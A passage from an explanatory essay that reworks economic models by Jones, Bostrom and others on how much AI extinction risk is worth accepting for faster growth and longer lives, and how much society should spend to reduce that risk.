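| Fall to match deaths | constant | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The cutoffs in the last row are the same as if AI had no effect on mortality. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, regardless of who they are. If one person dies and a newborn replaces them, the total doesn't change. So if the population size stays the same, the planner gives no weight to longer lives.

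Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach the same result in *The Paradox of Doom*, using a general model of discounting where m is the yearly chance that an individual dies and M is the yearly chance of extinction. A selfish individual multiplies next year's utility by (1 − M)(1 − m), because they must survive both risks to enjoy it. A planner who cares about a whole population of constant size multiplies it by 1 − M alone, because births replace the people who die.

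Their model also covers planners who care less about population size. The range runs from a planner who adds up everyone's utility, as Jones's does, to one who considers only average utility, so that population size itself doesn't matter. In the case in the table's first row, a planner exactly halfway between the two would accept a 17% risk for 10% growth and halved mortality.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a perspective from evolutionary biology, in which what matters is the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only about half of each parent's genes, so a birth doesn't fully replace a death, and lower mortality still has some value when the population is constant.

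Jones anticipates the worry that his result depends on permanent population growth. He replies with a simpler example in which N people are born each year, each of them lives for LE years, and nobody discounts the future. Once the population has settled down, yearly welfare is

(1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c).

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare, so a planner who takes the total view would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. The cutoff remains high even though population growth stops in this example.

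But the population in his example still doubles. For it to stay constant, births would have to halve when lifespans doubled. N · LE would then not change, and the planner would accept no risk. The example also ignores the century it takes for the population to double. With a discount rate of 2%, the cutoff falls from 50% to 30%. Even with no discounting, 50% is far below the 91% in his table, so permanent population growth does matter for the most extreme results.

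harsimony objects from the other side and calls it silly to assume that AI would change death rates but leave birth rates alone. AI might raise the number of births, and its benefits might also go to digital minds, if those count morally. The blog post therefore replaces b − m with the population growth rate. If AI raises that rate from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts a 52% risk for a singularity. The acceptable risk rises in a straight line with the growth rate, so fast enough population growth would justify almost certain extinction. A society that kept making decisions this way would eventually destroy itself.

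To prevent this, harsimony makes extra people count for less as the population grows. Using the logarithm of population lowers the cutoff to 36%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the post sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the people alive now count for nothing. Applying a CRRA function to population lowers the cutoff to 8%, close to the 7.1% for a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, as one would expect if further people add almost nothing.

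It's hard to accept that longer lives have no value when the population is constant. Most people would prefer a world where everyone lives to 160 over one where twice as many people are born and each dies at 80. The planner's sum leaves out grief, the loss of skills and relationships, and each person's own interest in staying alive.

The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, including that last interest. The planner then ignores births, so the discount rate is a person's own impatience plus their mortality rate. If impatience is 1% a year, halving mortality lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, exactly as in Jones's baseline. His 29% cutoff therefore also holds when only people alive today count. The cutoffs above 90% do not, because even with no impatience, existing people with γ = 2 would accept an extinction risk of at most about 52%. The philosopher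 Nick Bostrom also counts only existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

So the case for accepting an extinction risk of about 29% is stronger on the person-affecting view than on the total view, where it depends on a guess about births. Births per person have generally fallen as people have lived longer, so the table's first row seems an unreliable guide to how much risk a planner who holds the total view should accept.

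### Death rates that rise with age

The person-affecting reading still relies on the model's unrealistic assumption that a person of 90 is no more likely to die this year than a person of 20. Life expectancy is then 1 divided by the mortality rate, so halving the mortality rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

Real death rates rise steeply with age. According to WorldDisk's *Gompertz Makeham law of mortality*, they rise by about 8.5% with each year of age, so they double about every eight years. If AI halved the death rate at every age, a 78-year-old would face the same risk of dying as a 70-year-old does today. The same eight-year shift would apply at every age, so life expectancy at birth would rise by about eight years.

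Figures from Japan also imply that halving death rates would add far less than the extra century in Jones's model. Peter Attia, a doctor who writes about longevity, reports that raising the life expectancy of Japanese men from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in death rates at all ages. Seven successive cuts of that size would halve death rates, which suggests a gain of about seven years. For Japanese women, he reports that going from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut. Three such cuts would halve death rates, which suggests a gain of about three years. The estimate for women looks too low, since under the eight-year rule a single 20.3% cut should add more than two years.

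To add 80 years to life expectancy under the eight-year rule, AI would have to divide death rates at every age by about 900. Curing individual diseases would not be enough, because people who no longer died of cancer would soon die of something else. Slowing ageing would do much more. If death rates after age 30 doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, a 30-year-old could expect to live about 35 years longer.

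The simplest way to correct Jones's calculation is to keep his model but choose a mortality rate that adds eight years to life expectancy instead of a hundred. Mortality then falls from 1% to 0.93%, life expectancy rises from 100 years to 108, and the cutoffs are much lower.

| γ | Longer life only | With 10% growth | With a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

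If AI lengthens life by seven to ten years, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 8% to 9% with γ = 2 and 10% growth. Longer life still raises the acceptable risk, but at γ = 2 it no longer matters more than the extra consumption.

This correction is probably too large for people alive today, because everyone in the model, including the old, can expect to live another 100 years. An extra eight years is a much larger share of the years a real person has left. The next table shows results for people of different ages, using death rates that rise by 8.5% with each year of age and are set so that a 40-year-old can expect to live another 41 years. It assumes that consumption stays constant and that people discount their own future by 1% a year.

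| Age | Expected years left today | After death rates halve | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 68 | 9% |
| 40 | 41 | 49 | 13% |
| 70 | 16 | 22 | 25% |

In Jones's model, the highest acceptable risk under the same conditions is 25% at every age. With realistic ageing, only the old would accept that much. They gain fewer years than the young, but those years are a larger share of what they have left and arrive sooner. If AI also brought 10% growth, a 40-year-old with γ = 2 would accept a risk of about 19%, compared with 6% for growth alone.

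Halving death rates makes a large risk easier to accept even with realistic ageing, but the increase in acceptable risk is about half as large as Jones's. These calculations also assume that, apart from discounting, an extra year at the end of a long life is worth as much as any other year.

### How far AI might lower death rates

Jones uses a halving of mortality as an illustration. He notes that people already use AI to predict how proteins fold, discover drugs and evaluate images. But these are advances in research and diagnosis. A new drug has to pass trials and reach patients before it can lower death rates, and predicting a protein's shape is an early step in that process.

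Recent trends in longevity don't suggest that death rates are about to halve. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports on a study of the world's longest-lived populations by S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues. In Hong Kong, the longest-lived of these populations, they expect 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, compared with 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys in the United States.

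*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* likewise describes slower gains in life expectancy, especially in Western Europe, but gives reasons for optimism. Life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, many people thought medicine had little left to achieve after nearly eliminating infectious diseases. Progress against heart disease then brought large new gains. Better prevention and treatment of cancer and dementia might bring similar gains.

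How well past trends predict future gains is also disputed. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that medicine has so far treated the symptoms of ageing and that treating its causes should achieve much more, though it concedes that such treatments haven't yet reached patients on any large scale. If AI made them work, the gain could be far more than eight years, and an extrapolation from past death rates would miss it. But no one knows yet whether AI could do this, and the planner has to accept the extinction risk before finding out.

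Medical progress without AI also lowers the cutoff, because AI would then be bringing forward a benefit that people were going to get anyway. Jones's scenario without AI includes ordinary economic growth but keeps mortality at 1% forever. If ordinary research would instead halve mortality after 50 years, the cutoff in his model falls from 29% to 20%, with γ = 2 and 10% growth from AI. If that research took only 30 years, the cutoff would fall to 15%.

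Delays in developing treatments reduce the cutoff too. If the planner takes the whole extinction risk today and growth rises to 10% immediately, but mortality halves only after 20 years of research and trials, the cutoff is 23%. This assumes medicine makes no progress without AI.

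## What changes when extra years of life are worth less and less

In Jones's model, extra consumption is worth less and less, but a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their thirtieth, apart from discounting. If extra years also lost value, longer life would justify less extinction risk. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is useful for testing how much less, because its simplest model has no diminishing returns and a far larger gain in years of life than Jones's.

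### From 40 years of life to 1,400

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view. He first compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) immediately with never launching it. He assumes the average person would live another 40 years without it (roughly global life expectancy minus global median age). With superintelligence, he supposes, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

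If the launch kills everyone with probability δ, expected remaining life is (1 − δ) · 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years as long as δ is below 97%.

The general formula also allows for a better life after the launch. Let m₀ and m₁ be the mortality rates without and with superintelligence, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. A person expects q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years without the launch and (1 − δ) · q₁/m₁ with it, so the cutoff is

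δ* = 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

With equal quality, this is Jones's formula for trading lives against lives, with the discounting removed.

The cutoff falls quickly as the number of added years shrinks. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom shows that doubling the quality of life as well would raise it to 67%. But if utility is bounded, extra consumption can't double the quality of life for people who are already well off. With γ = 2 and v = 6, yearly utility can rise only from 6 to 7, which gives a cutoff of 43%. Better health could improve life further, but the consumption curve doesn't measure that.

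A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, and said he had picked it to illustrate how much risk a longer life could outweigh. Without discounting, even 700 years gives a cutoff of 94%, so the exact number matters little compared with whether AI could stop ageing at all.

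### Discounting later years

Bostrom then discounts later years at 3% a year. As in Jones's model, the discount rate adds to the mortality rate m, so a person's remaining life is worth 1/(m + 0.03) discounted years.

The 40 years are then worth 1/0.055 = 18.2 discounted years, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/0.0307 = 32.6. The cutoff is

1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44%.

Bostrom's lower discount rate of 1.5% gives 61%, and his higher rate of 5% gives 32%.

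At a 3% discount rate, even living forever would be worth only 33.3 discounted years, which raises the cutoff to just 45%. Half of that value comes in the first 23 years. Most of the 1,400 years therefore add almost no value, and the number of deaths AI prevents in the next few decades matters most.

That makes the speed of medical progress important. If the whole extinction risk comes at launch but rejuvenation treatments reach people only 20 years later, the cutoff is still 95% without discounting. With 3% discounting, it falls to 21%, less than half of what it would be if the treatments arrived immediately.

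Another reader asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatments. Unequal access would lower the cutoff further. If only one person in ten received them, average remaining life would be 176 years, and the cutoff would still be 77% without discounting but about 7% with 3% discounting. At that lower cutoff, nine people in ten would be taking the risk for no gain in lifespan.

### Curvature over life-years

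Even without discounting, people may value extra years less when their lives are already long. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent.

He therefore makes the value of a life proportional to its remaining years raised to the power 0.74. Doubling the years now multiplies their value by 1.67 instead of 2, so the highest risk worth taking to double them falls from 50% to 40%. Going from 40 years to 1,400 multiplies the value by 13.9 instead of 35. The cutoff is

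1 − 1/13.9 = 93%.

Bostrom applies the power to the average number of years. If death rates are constant, applying the power to each possible lifespan before averaging gives the same cutoff.

The exponent comes from health economics, and Bostrom reports estimates of 0.65 to 0.85. One of his sources is *Towards a Better QALY Model* (2006), in which Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues studied quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the unit health economists use to compare treatments. Their survey used time trade-off questions, which ask how many years in good health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. They estimated values for 43 chronic health states, then tested which formula best predicted people's answers about health that changed over time. A power function with an exponent of 0.65 did much better than counting every year equally. That exponent would lower Bostrom's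 cutoff to 90%.

Bostrom subtracts the exponent from 1 to get γ = 0.26. This γ measures how quickly extra years lose value as a life gets longer, whereas the γ in the consumption models measures how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year. A person can have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years of life. Jones's planner, in effect, has a γ of 2 for consumption and zero for years. So Bostrom's low figure is not evidence that people value extra consumption more than Jones assumes.

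Curvature and discounting together lower the cutoff more than either does alone. Applying the 0.74 power to the discounted totals of 18.2 and 32.6 years gives a cutoff of 35%. For a gain of 20 years, the cutoff is 26% with curvature alone and 11% with both.

It is unclear how much of people's reluctance to gamble with their lives comes from the falling value of later years. *Towards a Better QALY Model* uses questions about trading length of life for health, which involve no risk of death. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured how people value life-years separately from how they treat probabilities. For gains in life, the value of extra years was almost proportional to their number, and pessimism about probabilities could explain the reluctance to gamble. If that is right, Bostrom's exponent should be closer to 1 and his cutoff closer to 97%. But surveys about ordinary lifespans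 can't show how much anyone would value their five-hundredth year.

### A limit on the value of a long life

With an exponent of 0.74, the value of a life still grows without limit, so a long enough life would justify any risk short of certain extinction. In the consumption models, the optimal choice becomes cautious only when utility has a nearby upper bound. The closest equivalent here is an upper bound on the value of a lifespan.

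Suppose a year of life t years from now is worth e^(−t/S) times as much as a year now, where S is a number of years that sets how quickly value runs out. The value of living another T years is then

S · (1 − e^(−T/S)),

which can never exceed S. If S is 40, a year of life 40 years from now is worth 37% of a year now, and one a century from now is worth 8%.

For someone alive today, this is the same as discounting at a rate of 1/S. With constant death rates, the expected value of a person's remaining life is therefore 1/(m + 1/S). When S is 40, that comes to 20 without superintelligence and 38.9 with it, so the cutoff is

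1 − 20/38.9 = 49%.

Adding 3% discounting on top lowers the cutoff to 30%.

The table shows other values of S, with no further discounting. The column for realistic ageing again uses a 40-year-old with a remaining life expectancy of 41 years and death rates that rise with age. The last column uses constant death rates and a gain of eight years, roughly what halving death rates would add.

| S | Value of a year 40 years from now | Cutoff, 1,400 years | Cutoff, 1,400 years, realistic ageing | Cutoff, 8 extra years |
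|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 97% | 97% | 17% |
| 250 | 85% | 84% | 82% | 14% |
| 80 | 61% | 65% | 59% | 11% |
| 40 | 37% | 49% | 36% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 32% | 15% | 6% |
| 10 | 2% | 19% | 4% | 3% |

Bostrom also tries a bounded function as a check, but he sets the equivalent of S at about 250 and applies the function to years he has already discounted. The bound is then so high that it barely affects his results, much as a γ of 1.01 bounds utility from consumption without making the planner cautious.

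Modelling ageing realistically lowers the cutoffs because, even without AI, most 40-year-olds will live through the decades that count most. Assuming a constant death rate overstates how many of them would die young, and therefore how much AI could help them in those decades.

Bounding the value of a lifespan weakens the case for accepting a large extinction risk, but it doesn't normally bring the cutoff down to a few per cent. The average American already has 86% of the highest possible yearly utility when γ = 2, while a 40-year-old can expect only 62% of the highest possible value of remaining life when S = 40, which leaves much more to gain.

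To lower the cutoff to 5% for a 1,400-year life, S would have to be about 11 with realistic ageing, or about 2 with constant death rates. Even with S = 11, a year of life 25 years from now would be worth only a tenth as much as a year now, and few people plan their lives that way. But if AI added only eight years, cutoffs below 10% would not require such an extreme assumption.

An abrupt limit can also lower the cutoff to a few per cent. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. With the ageing pattern in the table, a 40-year-old can already expect to live about 28 of the 30 years until they turn 70. Even if superintelligence let people live for centuries, it could raise that only to 29.7, so the cutoff would be between 5% and 6% if quality of life didn't change.

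Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and dependence that often come with it. Rejuvenation would remove much of that. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people can value life well beyond 70, even in poor health, but it doesn't show whether they would still value additional years after several centuries.

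On the total view, a limit of this kind has the strange consequence that welfare rises when an old person dies and a newborn takes their place, because the newborn's early years are worth more than the old person's later ones. With S = 40 counted from birth, constant death rates and a stable population, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200 would reduce total welfare by 42%, so even a perfectly safe treatment for ageing would look harmful. A limit on the value of a lifespan makes more sense as a description of one person's interests than as a rule for adding up welfare across generations.

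### Why the 97% is not a recommendation

Bostrom warns against reading his simplest result as advice. A reader commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the formula would equally justify killing 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% a 1,400-year life. Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that level. It ignores how gains and losses are distributed and counts later years as much as earlier ones.

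He also says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complex moral view, and leaves the interests of future generations for separate work.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom argues that the analysis also misses what existing people want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it is plausible.

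The falling value of extra years is unlikely to explain such a refusal on its own. Living to 1,000 would give the average person roughly 25 times as many remaining years. Someone would refuse a 20% risk in exchange only if the exponent on life-years were below 0.07, and a 1% risk only if it were below about 0.003. The published estimates that Bostrom cites are between 0.65 and 0.85. People who refused would probably have other reasons, such as wanting their children to grow up or humanity to survive. People who already exist have these wishes, but a calculation that adds up only each person's own years of life leaves the wishes out.

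Bostrom's later models also let the decision-maker wait for safer AI. The best delay is usually a few months or years. Much longer waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it slowly.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument for building AI quickly depends on how many people would die during a delay. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* similarly argues that if AI could bring cures a year sooner, and over 60 million more people would be alive to benefit, there would be a serious case for building it as fast as possible.

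But as in Jones's model, AI would add less if medical progress also came from other sources. The next table again compares launching immediately with never launching. It assumes constant death rates, equal quality of life and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch.

| Years left without superintelligence | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% |
| 80 | 94% | 28% |
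| 200 | 86% | 12% |
| 400 | 71% | 5.5% |
| 1,400 | 0% | 0% |

Without discounting, the cutoff stays high until other treatments provide most of the extra centuries. But longer lives also make waiting much less risky. Someone with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay. With 200 years left, the chance is 0.5%, so they could wait five times as long for safer AI at about the same risk of dying first.

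Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, to allow much more safety research. People's risk of dying during that wait would be about the same as their risk over less than ten years at current death rates. The treatments wouldn't have to exist yet, because people could plan for a longer life as soon as they had good reason to expect one.

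One reader fairly objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although they could change his conclusion considerably. His scenarios show what would follow if death rates fell, but his main results assume that death rates stay the same until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom thinks less advanced AI could help with medical research, but he expects any large fall in death rates to take time.

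Several readers also asked about cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Suppose preservation gives people a probability p of living another 1,400 years. If future years aren't discounted, expected life without an immediate launch rises from 40 years to 40 + 1,400p years, and the cutoff falls from 97% to 97% − p. A 50% chance of revival would lower it to 47%. With 3% discounting, revival a century or more from now would make much less difference.

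Bostrom replied that current cryonics methods may already preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone uses them. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make slower AI development better for people alive today. Even with that progress, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people before a safer superintelligence was ready.

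## Paying for safety, and the danger of standing still

So far the planner has either taken a risk or refused it, but a society can also pay to reduce it. When γ is 1 or more, spending on safety becomes a better use of money as people get richer, because the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption.

### Why health takes a growing share of income

Medicine is the most familiar example. In the simplest model of Hall and Jones (2007), people divide their income between consumption, c, and health spending, h, which buys extra years of life. Moving a dollar to health costs them u′(c) in every year they live, but each extra year it buys is worth u(c). The best division satisfies

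h/c = η · v(c),

where η (eta) is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. If η stays the same, health spending grows faster than consumption whenever v, the value of a year of life, is rising.

The United States spent about 5% of GDP on health in 1960 and more than 17% in recent years, according to Jones's *Research Summary* of his own work in the NBER Reporter (2013). The share also rose in every OECD country with data, so features unique to American health care can't fully explain the increase.

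A 17% share and a v of 6 imply that η is 0.034. The table keeps η at that value and shows the health share 50 years earlier, assuming consumption grew 2% a year, and after consumption doubles again.

| γ | 50 years earlier | Today | After consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| 2 | 5% | 17% | 31% |
| 3 | 1% | 17% | 47% |

The row for γ = 2 fits the American record well. It also comes close to the projection in a 2004 draft by Hall and Jones, in which health takes about 33% of spending by the middle of this century. They add that the share could, in principle, eventually approach 100%. But the fit is weak evidence for γ = 2, because better medicine would raise η, and the health share would then rise even with log utility.

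### When safety should slow growth

In *Life and Growth*, Jones asked what a society should do if new technology itself can kill. He compares growth to Russian roulette: nearly every new idea raises consumption, but there is a tiny chance that one will cause mass deaths. In Jones's simplest version, people live for two periods and choose how much consumption grows between them, g. Their chance of reaching the second period is e^(−δg), so faster growth is more dangerous. The best choice satisfies

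(1 + g) · v(c) = 1/δ,

where c is consumption in the second period.

With γ below 1, v levels off as people get richer, so growth never has to stop. In Jones's example, γ is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the constant ū is zero. Then v equals 2, and each generation sees consumption rise fivefold at a 33% risk of death. Society survives with shorter lives if each person faces that risk separately, but it is certain to go extinct eventually if everyone shares a single risk.

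When γ is 1 or more, v keeps rising, and growth stops once v reaches 1/δ. If δ is 0.1 and v is 6 today, consumption stops growing at the same levels as in Jones's first AI model with a 1% annual risk. Jones concludes that safety eventually takes priority over growth for many standard utility functions, including log utility. This result only requires the value of life to keep rising faster than consumption, which can happen even when utility is unbounded.

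Jones's fuller model lets society choose what to invent. Scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. For example, an engineer can make a car engine more powerful or less polluting. Growth then slows but doesn't stop. In one illustration, it falls from 4% a year to 1%.

The condition on γ is also stricter in this version. The case for moving resources into saving lives depends on v multiplied by the number of avoidable deaths that remain. In a rich society, v rises by about (γ−1)% when consumption rises by 1%, but successful safety work leaves fewer deaths to prevent. If 1% more life-saving goods cut those deaths by 0.5%, the shift towards safety continues only if γ is above 1.5, and if they cut deaths by 1%, only if γ is above 2.

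### How much to spend against AI risk

Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

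The comparison is loose. The pandemic still killed 1.3 million Americans, so the 4% loss of output did not eliminate a 0.3% risk. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

In his second argument, he values a life at $10 million, which makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year, if the money removed the whole risk.

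Money may not achieve that, so Jones builds a model in which spending x reduces the extinction risk δ(x). People choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · W,

where y is income and W is the discounted value of the rest of their lives. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of life).

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. The formula is the one for health spending, with the risk of extinction added. Using values he considers low for all three terms, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

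In his full calculation, the risk is 1% without any spending, and at most half of it is avoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, that γ is 2, and that people care only about themselves. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

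Changing one assumption at a time gives optimal spending between 5.9% of GDP a year, if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, and 29.5%, if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

Optimal safety spending in the model first rises and then falls as the spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the avoidable risk, the optimal amount is 7.2% of GDP a year. At 50% effectiveness it is 15.8%, but at 80% it falls to 12.5%, because less money is enough to remove most of the avoidable risk.

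### Would the spending pay for itself?

These results appear to be too high. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The spending is more than three times that amount, yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is even higher.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years before the danger as a single period, so one unit of income is ten years of GDP. But it values a life at 180 units, which comes from dividing $10 million by one year's consumption. That makes a life worth ten times too much relative to the spending. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the results.

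The next table repeats the calculation with both quantities in the same units, keeping Jones's other baseline assumptions.

| Risk without spending | Best spending, Jones's equation | Best spending, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

When the units match, it is best to spend nothing unless the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Fewer than one in five of Jones's simulations, in which the risk is never above 2%, would then justify any spending. But the case for spending a lot still holds if the risk is 5%, the experts' median estimate.

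Even then, the best amount to spend depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. At a 5% risk, it is best to spend nothing if a whole year's GDP would remove less than 28% of the avoidable risk.

The choice of γ matters little at today's incomes. The next table again assumes that the risk is 5% and that a given share of GDP always buys the same reduction in risk.

| γ | Best spending today | After consumption doubles |
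|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% of GDP a year | 10.7% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 21% |

Planners with a high γ spend slightly less on safety today than planners with a low γ, because giving up consumption hurts them more. Once people are twice as rich, the high-γ planners spend more, because the value of life has risen much more for them.

Jones's more modest conclusion in his slides is easier to defend. He says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That is about $280 per person a year, which is worth paying if ten years of it lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points. On the baseline curve, the spending lowers the risk by less than this, so it would have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. That seems plausible for a small programme, which can fund the most promising work first.

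### What Lashkari questions

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness but questioned most of its inputs. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he notes that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that fighting it had a well-defined cost. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% on preventing it, although its trends are more predictable than AI's and its catastrophes more concrete.

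He also doubts the surveys behind the risk estimates. People handle small probabilities badly, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Critics he quotes say that the largest survey asked its questions from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These doubts matter more once the units match, because the best spending is then zero at a 1% risk and 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk.

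Lashkari also objects that Jones takes AI's development as given and asks only how much to spend on safety, when most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A society might get more safety by building AI differently or more slowly than by spending more on a separate safety programme. Lashkari adds that people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology, so a single decision at the start leaves out the value of waiting for information.

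### Refusing growth is safe only if the present is safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner challenge this literature's common assumption that a society is safe if it refuses new technology. Like Gan, they separate danger that accumulates with time, which they call state risk, from danger that accumulates with progress, which they call transition risk.

If a country keeps nuclear weapons for a century, it faces a century of state risk even if it invents nothing. A dangerous experiment creates transition risk whether it happens this year or in 20 years.

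If all the danger is state risk, faster progress is safer. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology levels that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year. If growth is 2% and the passage takes 50 years, the total risk is 4.9%. Doubling the growth rate halves the time and cuts the total to 2.5%. Stopping halfway leaves the annual risk in place forever, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The annual risk may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

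A planner who discounts the future may care little about what happens eventually. To see how much the argument changes Jones's one-off gamble, suppose the world without AI faces a permanent extinction risk of 0.1% a year. The table gives the cutoffs for 10% growth with γ = 2 and death rates otherwise unchanged.

| Effective discount rate | No existing risk | AI leaves the 0.1% in place | AI removes the 0.1% |
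|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.55% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 18% |

An existing danger hardly affects the decision unless AI reduces it. If AI removes it entirely, the cutoff roughly doubles at Jones's discount rate. A more patient planner also becomes more willing to gamble, which reverses Jones's result, because the existing danger threatens the distant future that this planner cares about. But the last column rests on the strong assumption that AI would protect people from every other danger and add none of its own after the gamble.

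### How wealth could end the danger

Faster progress helps only if technology eventually leads somewhere safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth could make it safe. The details here come from the December 2024 version of their paper, in which the annual risk of catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β.

A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. The planner chooses x, the fraction of A that people consume, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. A 1% improvement in technology raises the annual risk by α% if x stays fixed, and cutting x by 1% lowers the risk by β%.

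They assume that β is greater than α. A society that spends all its gains from new technology on safety can then keep its consumption constant and lower the risk. If β were smaller, consumption would have to fall towards zero to avoid catastrophe.

The planner weighs a little more consumption against the danger it brings. Raising x by 1% adds 1% to consumption, C, which is worth C^(1−γ), and raises the annual risk by β%. Once it is worth paying for safety at all, the two sides balance at

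δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV),

where V is the value of humanity's whole future. With γ above 1, V approaches an upper limit while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the annual risk falls exponentially and the total risk over all time is finite. With γ = 1, the annual risk still falls to zero, but only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. With γ below 1, it settles at a constant level above zero.

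Humanity therefore has a chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if γ is greater than 1. In this model, the curvature that limits the benefits of growth also makes survival possible.

While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the annual risk grows with technology. Once people are richer, the planner spends more and more on safety, and the risk declines. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used it to describe pollution in countries as they get richer.

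In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. The annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 65%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

| γ | Eventual fall in annual risk | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slows towards zero | 0% |
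| 1.01 | 0.01% a year | about 2% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% a year | 65% |
| 2 | 0.7% a year | about 84% |
| 3 | 1% a year | about 95% |

When γ is just above 1, survival is possible but very unlikely, so the exact threshold matters less than how far γ is above it. A higher γ also raises the value of a year of life, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. Here that value rises from 4 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 to about 40 at γ = 3, which accounts for part of the improvement.

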